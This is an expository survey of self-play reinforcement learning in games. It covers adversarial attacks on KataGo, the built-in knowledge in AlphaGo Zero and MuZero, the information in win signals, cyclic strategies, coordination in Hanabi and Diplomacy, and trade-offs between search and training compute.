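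In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the points around it. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs with it without a computer's help.

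KataGo's training suggests why it had not learned to defend against this attack. Self-play corrects a mistake only if the mistake loses games. The attack takes many moves to set up, and they would be wasted against a competent defender, so a strong player rarely creates such positions. When a ring does form in self-play, the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the side that could capture the ring has no reason to try. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the error. Searching further helps less than one might expect, because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

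KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers could still beat the defended networks, one of them in 91 per cent of games. The researchers made another by retraining an earlier attacker, and it won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. After KataGo's developers added positions from that attack too, the researchers trained a third attacker that built a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

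The defence made the attack harder, but KataGo had still not learned to judge rings in general, which the researchers say is easy for a person. Their tests end with the May 2024 network, so they don't show whether later versions have fixed the problem. Even with a superhuman rating, KataGo's judgement deserves more trust in positions that its own games often reach, including the openings that professionals now study, than in positions that only a very strange opponent would create.

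## What the rules contribute

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but DeepMind still gave it some knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list this knowledge under the heading "Domain Knowledge". The list covers everything a developer would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same type.

### What DeepMind supplied

The list has four items:

- The rules. The program can obtain the legal moves in any position, the position that follows each move, and the result of a finished game. A game can last at most 722 moves, which is twice the number of points on the board.
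- A scoring method called Tromp-Taylor. It gives each player one point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that connects only to that player's stones. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are as good as captured, but a program that plays random moves can't do this, and its games may stop before either side has enclosed any territory. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives a definite result even then.
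- The shape of the board. The network receives the position as a 19 by 19 image. The input includes the last eight positions, because Go forbids certain repetitions and the current stones don't show which moves would cause one.
- Symmetry. Besides rotations and reflections of the board, DeepMind used the fact that swapping the colours changes nothing that matters, apart from komi, the points White receives for moving second. The network therefore always receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move.

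Silver and colleagues treat the rest as ordinary engineering. They took the network's design from image recognition and chose training settings to suit it. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings for the strongest play, using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, DeepMind tuned them again using the network from the three-day run. So although each run began with random moves, its search settings had been tuned using a network from an earlier run.

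The list doesn't include any information about which moves are good. According to Silver and colleagues, all previous Go programs excluded moves that fill the player's own eyes, even though such moves are legal. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's stones. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't do that in one move. A player who fills one of them may lose the whole group. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid such moves.

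### How the program uses the rules

The software that applies the rules, called a simulator, produces the training games and gives the search the position that each possible move would lead to.

A program that knows the rules can generate new games indefinitely, while a collection of human games grows only as fast as people play. AlphaGo Zero could have kept playing for as long as DeepMind paid for the computers. Almost all of the computation goes to running the network, since working out the position after a move takes very little.

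A simulator also lets the program try a move, follow the consequences, then go back and try another. No collection of games allows this, because the record of a game shows what happened after the move the player chose, but not what would have happened after a different one. If games in the three-day run lasted 200 moves on average, the program played about a billion moves and ran more than 1.5 trillion simulations to choose them.

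The simulator is also always right, which matters more the further the program looks ahead. A simulator with a 1 per cent chance of error at each move would get all the positions in a 20-move continuation right only about 82 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero may misjudge the position at the end of a continuation, but that position is always the one the moves would produce in a real game.

### Did AlphaGo Zero start from a blank slate?

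Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, meaning from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is misleading. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, describes what any person or machine can do as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and almost no *a* beyond a procedure for learning from rewards.

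AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in the tree search, the rules and the format of the board. The network's convolutional layers detect the same patterns everywhere on the board, so the program can recognise a shape in one corner after learning it in another. Marcus argues that the decision to use symmetry in Go but not in chess presumably also came from human knowledge of the games. The European Go champion Fan Hui co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

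Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He thinks it plausible that the Atari system could not have mastered Go, in which case part of AlphaGo Zero's success came from what DeepMind had built in. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and didn't report the failure, but his only evidence is that the experiment would have been easy to run.

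The built-in parts are general or easy to state, however, and they contain no strategy. The rules of Go fit on a page. The same tree search works in chess and shogi, and AlphaZero did not use symmetry even in Go. These parts alone do not make a program strong. Earlier Go programs had the rules, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and hand-written advice about good moves, but reached only a strong amateur level.

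Marcus is right that "blank slate" is a poor description of AlphaGo Zero. The program started with the rules, a suitable search and a suitable network, and its success doesn't show that a program could succeed with less. But when people say it learned without human knowledge, they usually mean knowledge of how to play well, and DeepMind didn't supply any. Whether that knowledge was in some sense already contained in the rules is a separate question.

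Marcus accepted that the same method might well work for other two-player games without hidden information or chance. But he thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge, and he noted that its programs could not learn the rules of a new game. DeepMind's next program did not use the rules in its search.

### How MuZero searches without the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator in AlphaZero's search with a model that it learns. The model consists of three functions, which train together as neural networks:

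- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the positions observed so far into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state. It also predicts any immediate reward r, such as points in a video game. Go, chess and shogi have no rewards before the end of the game.
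- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), computes a policy and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

To consider a move in Go, MuZero uses h to compute s⁰ from the actual board. It then applies g to s⁰ and the move to get s¹, and f gives the value of s¹ and the probabilities of the opponent's replies. To follow one of these replies, it applies g again. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that each branch leads to a hidden state instead of a board.

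In training, MuZero takes a position from one of its own games and runs the next five moves of that game through g. At each step it compares its predictions with AlphaZero's usual targets for the real position, the search probabilities π and the final result z. For board games, the loss is

l = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [(zₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² − πₜ₊ₖ·log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖²

This is AlphaZero's loss summed over the starting position and the five that follow. It doesn't compare the hidden state with the real board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict good moves and results.

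After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero, which had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, kept up in Go with AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, even when both had 10 seconds per move.

Superhuman search in these games therefore doesn't require an exact simulator, and Marcus was too pessimistic about removing the rules. MuZero kept the tree search and convolutional layers, so its success doesn't show whether a program could do without them.

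### How accurate the learned model is

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the key difference between the two programs is where their search model comes from, and warns that a learned model can be biased. Other researchers have measured how far MuZero's model departs from the real game.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on five games, including Go on a 9 by 9 board and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. They added a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board. In both board games, the pictures were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry by 20 moves ahead. They were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final program no longer reached.

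In one Gomoku search, MuZero explored impossible positions by placing a stone on an occupied point and continuing after Black had won. This did little harm, because the estimated value still favoured Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of a game. MuZero's training prepares it for this by treating the result of a finished game as fixed.

Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays well despite these errors because the search averages many values. If μ is the true value of a move and δ₁, …, δₙ are the errors in n estimates, the average is

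μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

Averaging estimates helps only when their errors go in different directions, as they seemed to do in Go. If a move's true value is 0.2, estimates of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 are all wrong but average exactly 0.2. If every estimate were 0.3 too high, the average would also be 0.3 too high. More simulations kept improving play in both board games, but in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the model was less accurate, play got worse after thousands of simulations. These networks were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move, so the size of the errors may not carry over to the original MuZero.

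In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues asked how well MuZero's model can evaluate a way of playing that MuZero doesn't use itself. They trained 80 MuZero programs on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned in the real task. The predictions were less accurate the more the actions differed from those MuZero had chosen during training.

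The search largely avoids this weakness because MuZero's policy directs it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. But according to He and colleagues, the model gives limited help in finding a policy very different from the current one. They tested no board games, and DeepMind's results with long searches suggest that the model is more reliable in Go.

MuZero learns enough about the game to predict the results of moves it is likely to consider, whereas AlphaZero's simulator gives the correct position after any legal move, however bad. Saying that MuZero "learned the rules" therefore overstates what it learned.

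### What MuZero still takes from the real game

MuZero can do without the rules only during its search. It still needs access to the real game when it makes a move (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

| What the program needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the current position | Simulator | Real game |
| Legal moves further ahead in the search | Simulator | Learned policy |
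| Result of a possible move during search | Exact position from the simulator | Hidden state from g |
| End of the game during search | Simulator stops there and gives the result | Model predicts the value and may continue |
| Position after a move actually played | Simulator | Real game |
| Result of a finished game | Simulator | Real game |

The model's errors don't build up over a whole game because MuZero observes the true new position after each move and starts its next search from there. The search can include illegal moves further ahead, but MuZero never plays one. Because the games in its training data contain only legal moves, the policy soon learns to give illegal ones very low probabilities. Training also uses the true result of every finished game to correct the value estimates.

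The abstract of the MuZero paper says that the program had no knowledge of the game rules. That is true of its search, but DeepMind used the rules in designing other parts of the program. It designed a separate move encoding for each game, which for chess included the pieces to which a pawn can promote. It also increased the history that the network receives in chess from 8 positions to 100, so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. Some draws in chess depend on earlier moves, such as when the same position occurs three times.

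MuZero searched with a learned model instead of a simulator, but its training data still came from the real game. A program can learn without being given the rules, but it needs an environment that applies them correctly over millions of games, including when the program tries a bad or unusual move.

Records of expert play can be a poor substitute for an environment that enforces the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier work on OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello. A version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games once researchers replaced even a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones. A version trained on computer-generated games did not have this problem. The evidence is indirect because neither version learned by self-play, but it suggests that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly in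 familiar games without learning rules that hold in unfamiliar ones.

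## What the win signal contributes

The rules of Go also determine who won a finished game, and that result was the only feedback AlphaGo Zero received on how well it had played. The result contains very little information compared with what the program learned.

### How much information the results carry

If one side wins with probability p, the result of a game carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

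bits of information. This is 1 bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, when both sides are equally likely to win, and less when one side is the favourite. The 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run therefore supplied at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. A photograph taken with a phone is usually larger.

The moves of a human game can carry much more information than the win signal. A choice among 362 moves conveys up to 8.5 bits, so a game of 200 moves conveys up to 1,700. The real figure is much lower because many moves are easy to predict.

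Silver and colleagues report that the network trained for 700,000 steps in that first run, with 2,048 positions per step, or about 1.4 billion positions in total. The result of each of the 4.9 million games therefore served as a training target about 290 times on average, and the repetition added no information about who had won. But each position also had its own search target, the 362 probabilities in π. Most of the detail in the training data came from these targets, which the program computed from the rules and the network's own estimates.

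The figure of 0.6 megabytes covers only the games that the program played. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the rules to score that position too. Late in a game, the search can therefore produce exact results for many continuations that the program never plays.

### From results to better moves

The result of a game doesn't show which moves caused it. The loser may have played a hundred good moves and one terrible one, yet the training data labels all of the loser's positions −1, including those in which the loser was far ahead.

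Averaging over many games solves much of this problem. Suppose similar positions come up in 1,000 games and the player to move wins 700 of them. The average result is (700 − 300)/1,000 = 0.4, and the network minimizes its value error in training by predicting 0.4. Any single result, +1 or −1, is far from 0.4, but if the games are independent, the average of 1,000 is typically off by only about 0.03.

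The search favours moves that lead to positions with higher values, so the network learns to prefer better moves even though no game result shows which moves those are.

Without game results, the cycle of search and training could reinforce its own mistakes. If a network overvalued captured stones, the search would favor captures, and training on the search's choices would make captures even more likely. The results correct this if players who chase captures keep losing.

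Even the game results depended slightly on the network's evaluations, because AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it evaluated as lost. To check these resignations, DeepMind made the program play 10 per cent of its games to the end. DeepMind set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it would have resigned.

### A score that needs no judge

Software scores each finished game, so a player can't improve the result by making a position look impressive, as a student might with an essay.

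The win signal also measures exactly what Go players are trying to achieve. Developers often have to train a system on a substitute for what they want, such as clicks instead of a web page's usefulness, and the system may then improve the substitute without improving the real thing. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty, so the program had no incentive to win by a large margin. One of the self-play games in the AlphaGo Zero paper, from hour 70 of training, ended in a half-point win for White.

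### An opponent of the right strength

A game against a much weaker or much stronger opponent teaches little, because the result is almost certain beforehand. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain this with the Elo formula in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. If a player's chance of winning is p, a small improvement in its rating changes that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the result becomes certain. The table shows how quickly both this effect and the information in a result shrink as the players become less evenly matched.

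| Rating lead | Chance of winning | Information per game | Effect of a small improvement, relative to an equal match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 1.00 bits | 100 per cent |
| 200 | 76 per cent | 0.80 bits | 73 per cent |
| 400 | 91 per cent | 0.44 bits | 33 per cent |
| 800 | 99 per cent | 0.08 bits | 4 per cent |

No fixed opponent would have suited the whole of AlphaGo Zero's training. It started by playing random moves and would have lost every game against AlphaGo Lee. By the end of the 40-day run, it was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts it would lose about one game in 4,000.

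Self-play keeps the opponent from being too weak or too strong, because the opponent improves along with the learner. Human players need clubs and rating lists to find well-matched opponents, and teachers have to choose exercises of the right difficulty. A self-play program gets a well-matched opponent automatically, from its first random games to a level where no person could usefully challenge it.

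### When beating oneself means progress

A program can beat its previous version without being better at the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, but loses to one who always chooses scissors, who in turn loses to the one who always chooses rock. A self-play program could cycle through these three strategies forever, beating its previous version every time and never getting stronger.

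*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. To measure how far a game departs from this, Balduzzi and colleagues write φ(v, w) for the advantage of player v over player w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. In the simplest transitive game, each player has a rating f, and the difference in ratings gives the advantage:

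φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The paper proves that every two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely cyclic game, each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out over all possible opponents.

Suppose that A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. If a player's advantage is its win rate minus 0.5, A has an advantage of 0.3 over B, B has 0.3 over C, and A has 0 over C. Averaging each player's advantage over all three players, with 0 against itself, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The differences between these ratings predict advantages of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. Subtracting these predictions from the actual advantages leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A has an advantage of 0.2 over B,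 B has 0.2 over C, and C has 0.2 over A.

Self-play works well when a game is mostly transitive, because beating the latest version then means beating the earlier ones too. In strongly cyclic games it can fail badly. Balduzzi's team tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide a limited number of troops among several battlefields and every division loses to some other division. Methods that trained against a population of earlier players did much better than self-play.

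An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it describes only the transitive part of playing strength and can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. AlphaGo Zero's smoothly rising rating is therefore good evidence that it improved against the players in DeepMind's tests, but not that it improved against every possible opponent.

### A target that does not depend on people

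Even a game with cycles can have a best way to play. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, even one who knows it.

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such an optimal policy. If u(x, y) is the first player's average result when the players use policies x and y, then

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

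The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The right side is the lowest result the second player can hold the first player to. Since the two are equal, neither player can do better than their guaranteed result if the other plays optimally.

Schmid illustrates worst-case reasoning with chess. One move wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies. Another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen against one. A player preparing for the worst case chooses the move that wins the pawn. A player who follows an optimal policy and plays both sides equally often can't lose on average to anyone, although someone who knows a particular opponent's habits might beat that opponent by more. In a game of perfect information such as Go, an optimal policy doesn't need randomness.

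The rules and the score alone determine this target, so a program can work towards it without knowing how people play. Human play that differs from the target is weaker. Self-play may still fail to reach the target, and the attacks on KataGo show that a superhuman program can be far from unbeatable.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation of why self-play nevertheless works in games like Go. In its account, all the ways of playing a game are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents the extent to which strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper's hypothesis is that the games people enjoy are narrow at the top and bottom and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. Average players have many styles that beat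 some opponents and lose to others, but among the very best, skill matters more than style. The players at the bottom lose on purpose, and the shape is narrow there because there are few ways to play as badly as possible.

The middle is extremely wide. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the construction, each player places stones on their own half of the board, which has 180 points. The order in which a player fills these points can encode an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including the cycle.

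These strategies are absurd, and the paper notes that people are unlikely to use them. But they show that a program can't realistically escape cycles by working through all of them.

The number of opponents a learner needs depends on how wide the spinning top is at the learner's level. In a simplified version of the model, every strategy belongs to a layer and beats everything in the layers below. If a learner always finds a strategy that beats its entire collection of opponents, it is guaranteed to improve once the collection is as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. In a purely transitive game, each layer holds one strategy, so a single opponent is enough, as in self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a suitable network or imitation of human games lets a program start higher up, where it needs less variety in its opponents. This would help explain why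 AlphaGo Zero, which searched before every move, did not need a population of different opponents.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating human games. It then trained in a league of programs that included "exploiters", which were meant to find weaknesses in the others.

To test the hypothesis, Czarnecki's team created about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying how far a search program looked ahead and including some players that tried to lose. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the population's oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a critical size, learning reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments on real games. A purely transitive game required only a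 single opponent, and no population was large enough for a purely cyclic one.

The simulation was deliberately pessimistic, because it always chose the weakest player that qualified. But the analysis used Go on a 3 by 3 board, so the shape of the full game remains an inference. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) adds the complication that, in data from AlphaStar's league, the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in the board game Hex.

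Human chess fits the hypothesis better. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion games from two websites to count cycles of three among players at different ratings. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became rarer at higher and lower ratings. The data don't cover play above human level, where the successful attacks on KataGo suggest that cycles still exist.

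### When success depends on a partner

The guarantee for optimal policies holds only when two players have opposite interests. According to Schmid, it fails with more players, and a stable combination of policies also becomes harder to find. Cooperation causes a related problem, because several excellent ways to work together may be incompatible. For example, driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, but only if everybody does the same.

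*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive 1 point for any of the first nine or 0.9 for the tenth, and otherwise they receive nothing. A program that practises with itself can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. But a second program, trained separately, will probably have settled on a different one. Their chance of matching is one in nine, so together they earn about 0.11 points on average. Two strangers who thought it through would both choose the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

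Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of policies, π¹ and π², that maximises their joint score J(π¹, π²). The paper's alternative, Other-Play, maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the nine equal levers. (It is unrelated to the φ that measured a player's advantage.) Agreeing to use the third lever doesn't help if the partner's third lever might be any of the nine. Training therefore favours the one choice that relabelling leaves unchanged.

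The team then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25. Everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Good players learn to read more into a hint than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of partners who use "blue" to mean "play your first card", which helps only if both know the code.

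Programs trained by self-play invented their own codes for hints. Programs trained with a strong method called SAD averaged 23.97 points when each played with itself. When researchers paired programs from separate training runs, the average fell to 2.52. In one pair, a hint that one program used to mean "discard your first card" meant "play your second card" to the other.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. When the two games were compared on the same order of cards, Other-Play did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in 3. The self-play program in this test was easier to work with than those that scored 2.52, since it averaged 20.99 with copies that differed only in their random starting numbers.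 Its poor results with people were therefore not just due to an unusually bad choice of program.

Later work solved much of the problem between programs. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained a program to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, while expecting sensible moves in the future. A random hint of "green" means only that the card is green, so the program can't rely on a secret code. The team then repeated the training, each time having the program interpret past moves as if its previous version had made them. This lets the program read more into a hint, but in a way that separate training runs can reproduce.

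The table gives average scores for two players. The human-like partner is a network trained to imitate people's games.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With the human-like partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth round | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD programs used different network designs, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the others. Even so, the scores show that programs can learn to cooperate almost perfectly with separately trained copies without human data, but do much worse with a partner that plays like a person.

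Some of the remaining gap comes from the partner's own mistakes. In the three-player game, the human-like network scored only 17.46 with copies of itself. But the best Off-Belief program scored 14.09 with that network, so the program's unfamiliarity with human habits probably still mattered. People's conventions are partly accidents of history, and Hanabi's rules and score don't determine which ones they use.

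### Diplomacy and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete as European powers, commanding armies and fleets. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack on an equal force fails without support, which often comes from another player, so players need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

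Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it learned to play in a way that was incompatible with programs trained first on human games. The paper concludes that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game. The comparison is informative because the orders and the map work in much the same way in both versions, but only the seven-player game requires allies.

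The same group's next program, Diplodocus, kept self-play but added human data. Its training discouraged it from straying too far from a policy that imitated people, roughly by maximising

u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

where u is the expected score, τ is the human-like policy, and KL measures how much the program's policy π differs from it. A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue a higher score. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Two versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo.

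Self-play can also cause programs to drift away from human language. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained programs to negotiate in English over a small collection of books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each side, and neither side could see the other's values. The programs first learned to imitate negotiations between people, then improved through reinforcement learning, scored by the value of the items they obtained. When both programs kept learning from each other, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers let only one of them learn and kept the other fixed as an imitator of people. The score was exact, but it measured only the value of the deal, so it did not penalize programs for departing from English if they could still understand each other.

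## What search, computing power and the network contribute

AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, in both its training games and its matches. Silver and colleagues also entered the network from the 40-day run in their tournament without search, so that it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. The network alone reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the complete program with five seconds of search per move.

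### Playing with and without search

The Elo formula turns these ratings into expected results for the bare network:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected score of the bare network |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 37 per cent |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 2 per cent |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1 game in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 game in 211,000 |

The last two figures come from applying the formula far beyond the range a tournament could measure, but the bare network would clearly almost never beat the complete program. Without looking ahead at all, the bare network came close to the strength of AlphaGo Fan, the version that defeated the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 GPUs. But it was far weaker than AlphaGo Lee, so AlphaGo Zero was probably superhuman because it searched during play.

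Search also helps in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program that learns similarly. AlphaZero's policy alone was rated 1,777, and 400 simulations per move raised this to 2,470. Leela's rating rose from 2,292 to 2,858. These gains are much smaller than the 2,130 points in Go, but the searches were much shorter. At the speed of its training games, AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds.

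Networks without search have since become very strong. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. But the best engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 computer chess rating list that puts Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444.

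### Search during training

AlphaGo Zero's bare network had trained on search results, so its rating of 3,055 does not measure what the program could have learned without search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of search during training and during play in MuZero, which searches with a learned model. MuZero uses search to produce the training targets for the policy, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. The team removed search from some of these uses.

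"On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports tests of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a 9 by 9 board, three video games, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Scores were put on a scale where an untrained program gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. A version that looked one step ahead to compute its training targets, and otherwise didn't search, had a median score of 46.7.

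| Uses of full search | Median of the eight tasks | 9 by 9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Moves in training games only | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 | 55.5 |
| Both uses in training, and the finished program's moves | 100 | 100 |

In most tasks, a program trained with search performed almost as well without it afterwards. The two exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright. In Go, using search to produce training targets also helped more than using it to choose better moves in the training games. In Sokoban, the version that used search only to choose moves during training learned nothing.

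The Go program won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, but only 40 per cent when it played without search. This difference of about 235 Elo points is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130, but this version of MuZero played on a small board, trained briefly and ran 150 simulations per move. The experiment supports the view that Go needs search in both training and play, but it can't show how much of the 2,130 points each would account for at AlphaGo Zero's scale.

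Longer searches in training also leave time for fewer games. Wu describes this as a conflict between the network's two outputs. The value output is trained on one noisy result per game, so it needs many games, even mediocre ones. The policy output needs searches long enough to find better moves than the network would choose on its own.

Wu's program KataGo therefore mixes full and fast searches. At the start of its main run, it gave a random quarter of the moves a full search of 600 simulations and the rest a fast search of 100, an average of 225 per move. Only the positions with a full search become training examples, but the result of every game helps train the program to predict who will win. In Wu's tests, this mix worked better than any of five fixed numbers of simulations between 100 and 600.

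### Exchanging training for search

A developer can make a program stronger by training it for longer or by letting it search more before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between the two. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could use that program as a fixed reference for his ratings.

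Between random and perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the total calculation used in training. Doubling the compute therefore adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points. Under the Elo formula, a network with that advantage has an expected score of 70 per cent against one trained with half as much compute, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Each additional row and column of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly, without the jumps that a few decisive insights might have produced.

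Jones points out that a very simple game would produce almost the same pattern. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 and the other 200, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps the patterns are similar because a program with more compute has more strategies to choose from, but Jones treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence.

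He took networks trained with searches of 64 positions per move and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move when playing on the 9 by 9 board. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play.

For example, suppose a program searches 450 positions per move. With ten times the training, and a network that takes no more computation to run, it would need only 30 positions to play equally well. With a hundred times the training, it would need 2. Once the program searches only one position, more training can't reduce the search any further.

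Whether the additional training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If training uses T units of computing power and all later play uses P, ten times the training changes the total from T + P to 10T + P/15, which is lower only if P is more than about 9.6 times T. Additional training therefore makes sense for a program that serves millions of users, but one built for a single championship match should search more instead.

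Jones had expected search during play to need much less computing power than training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise.

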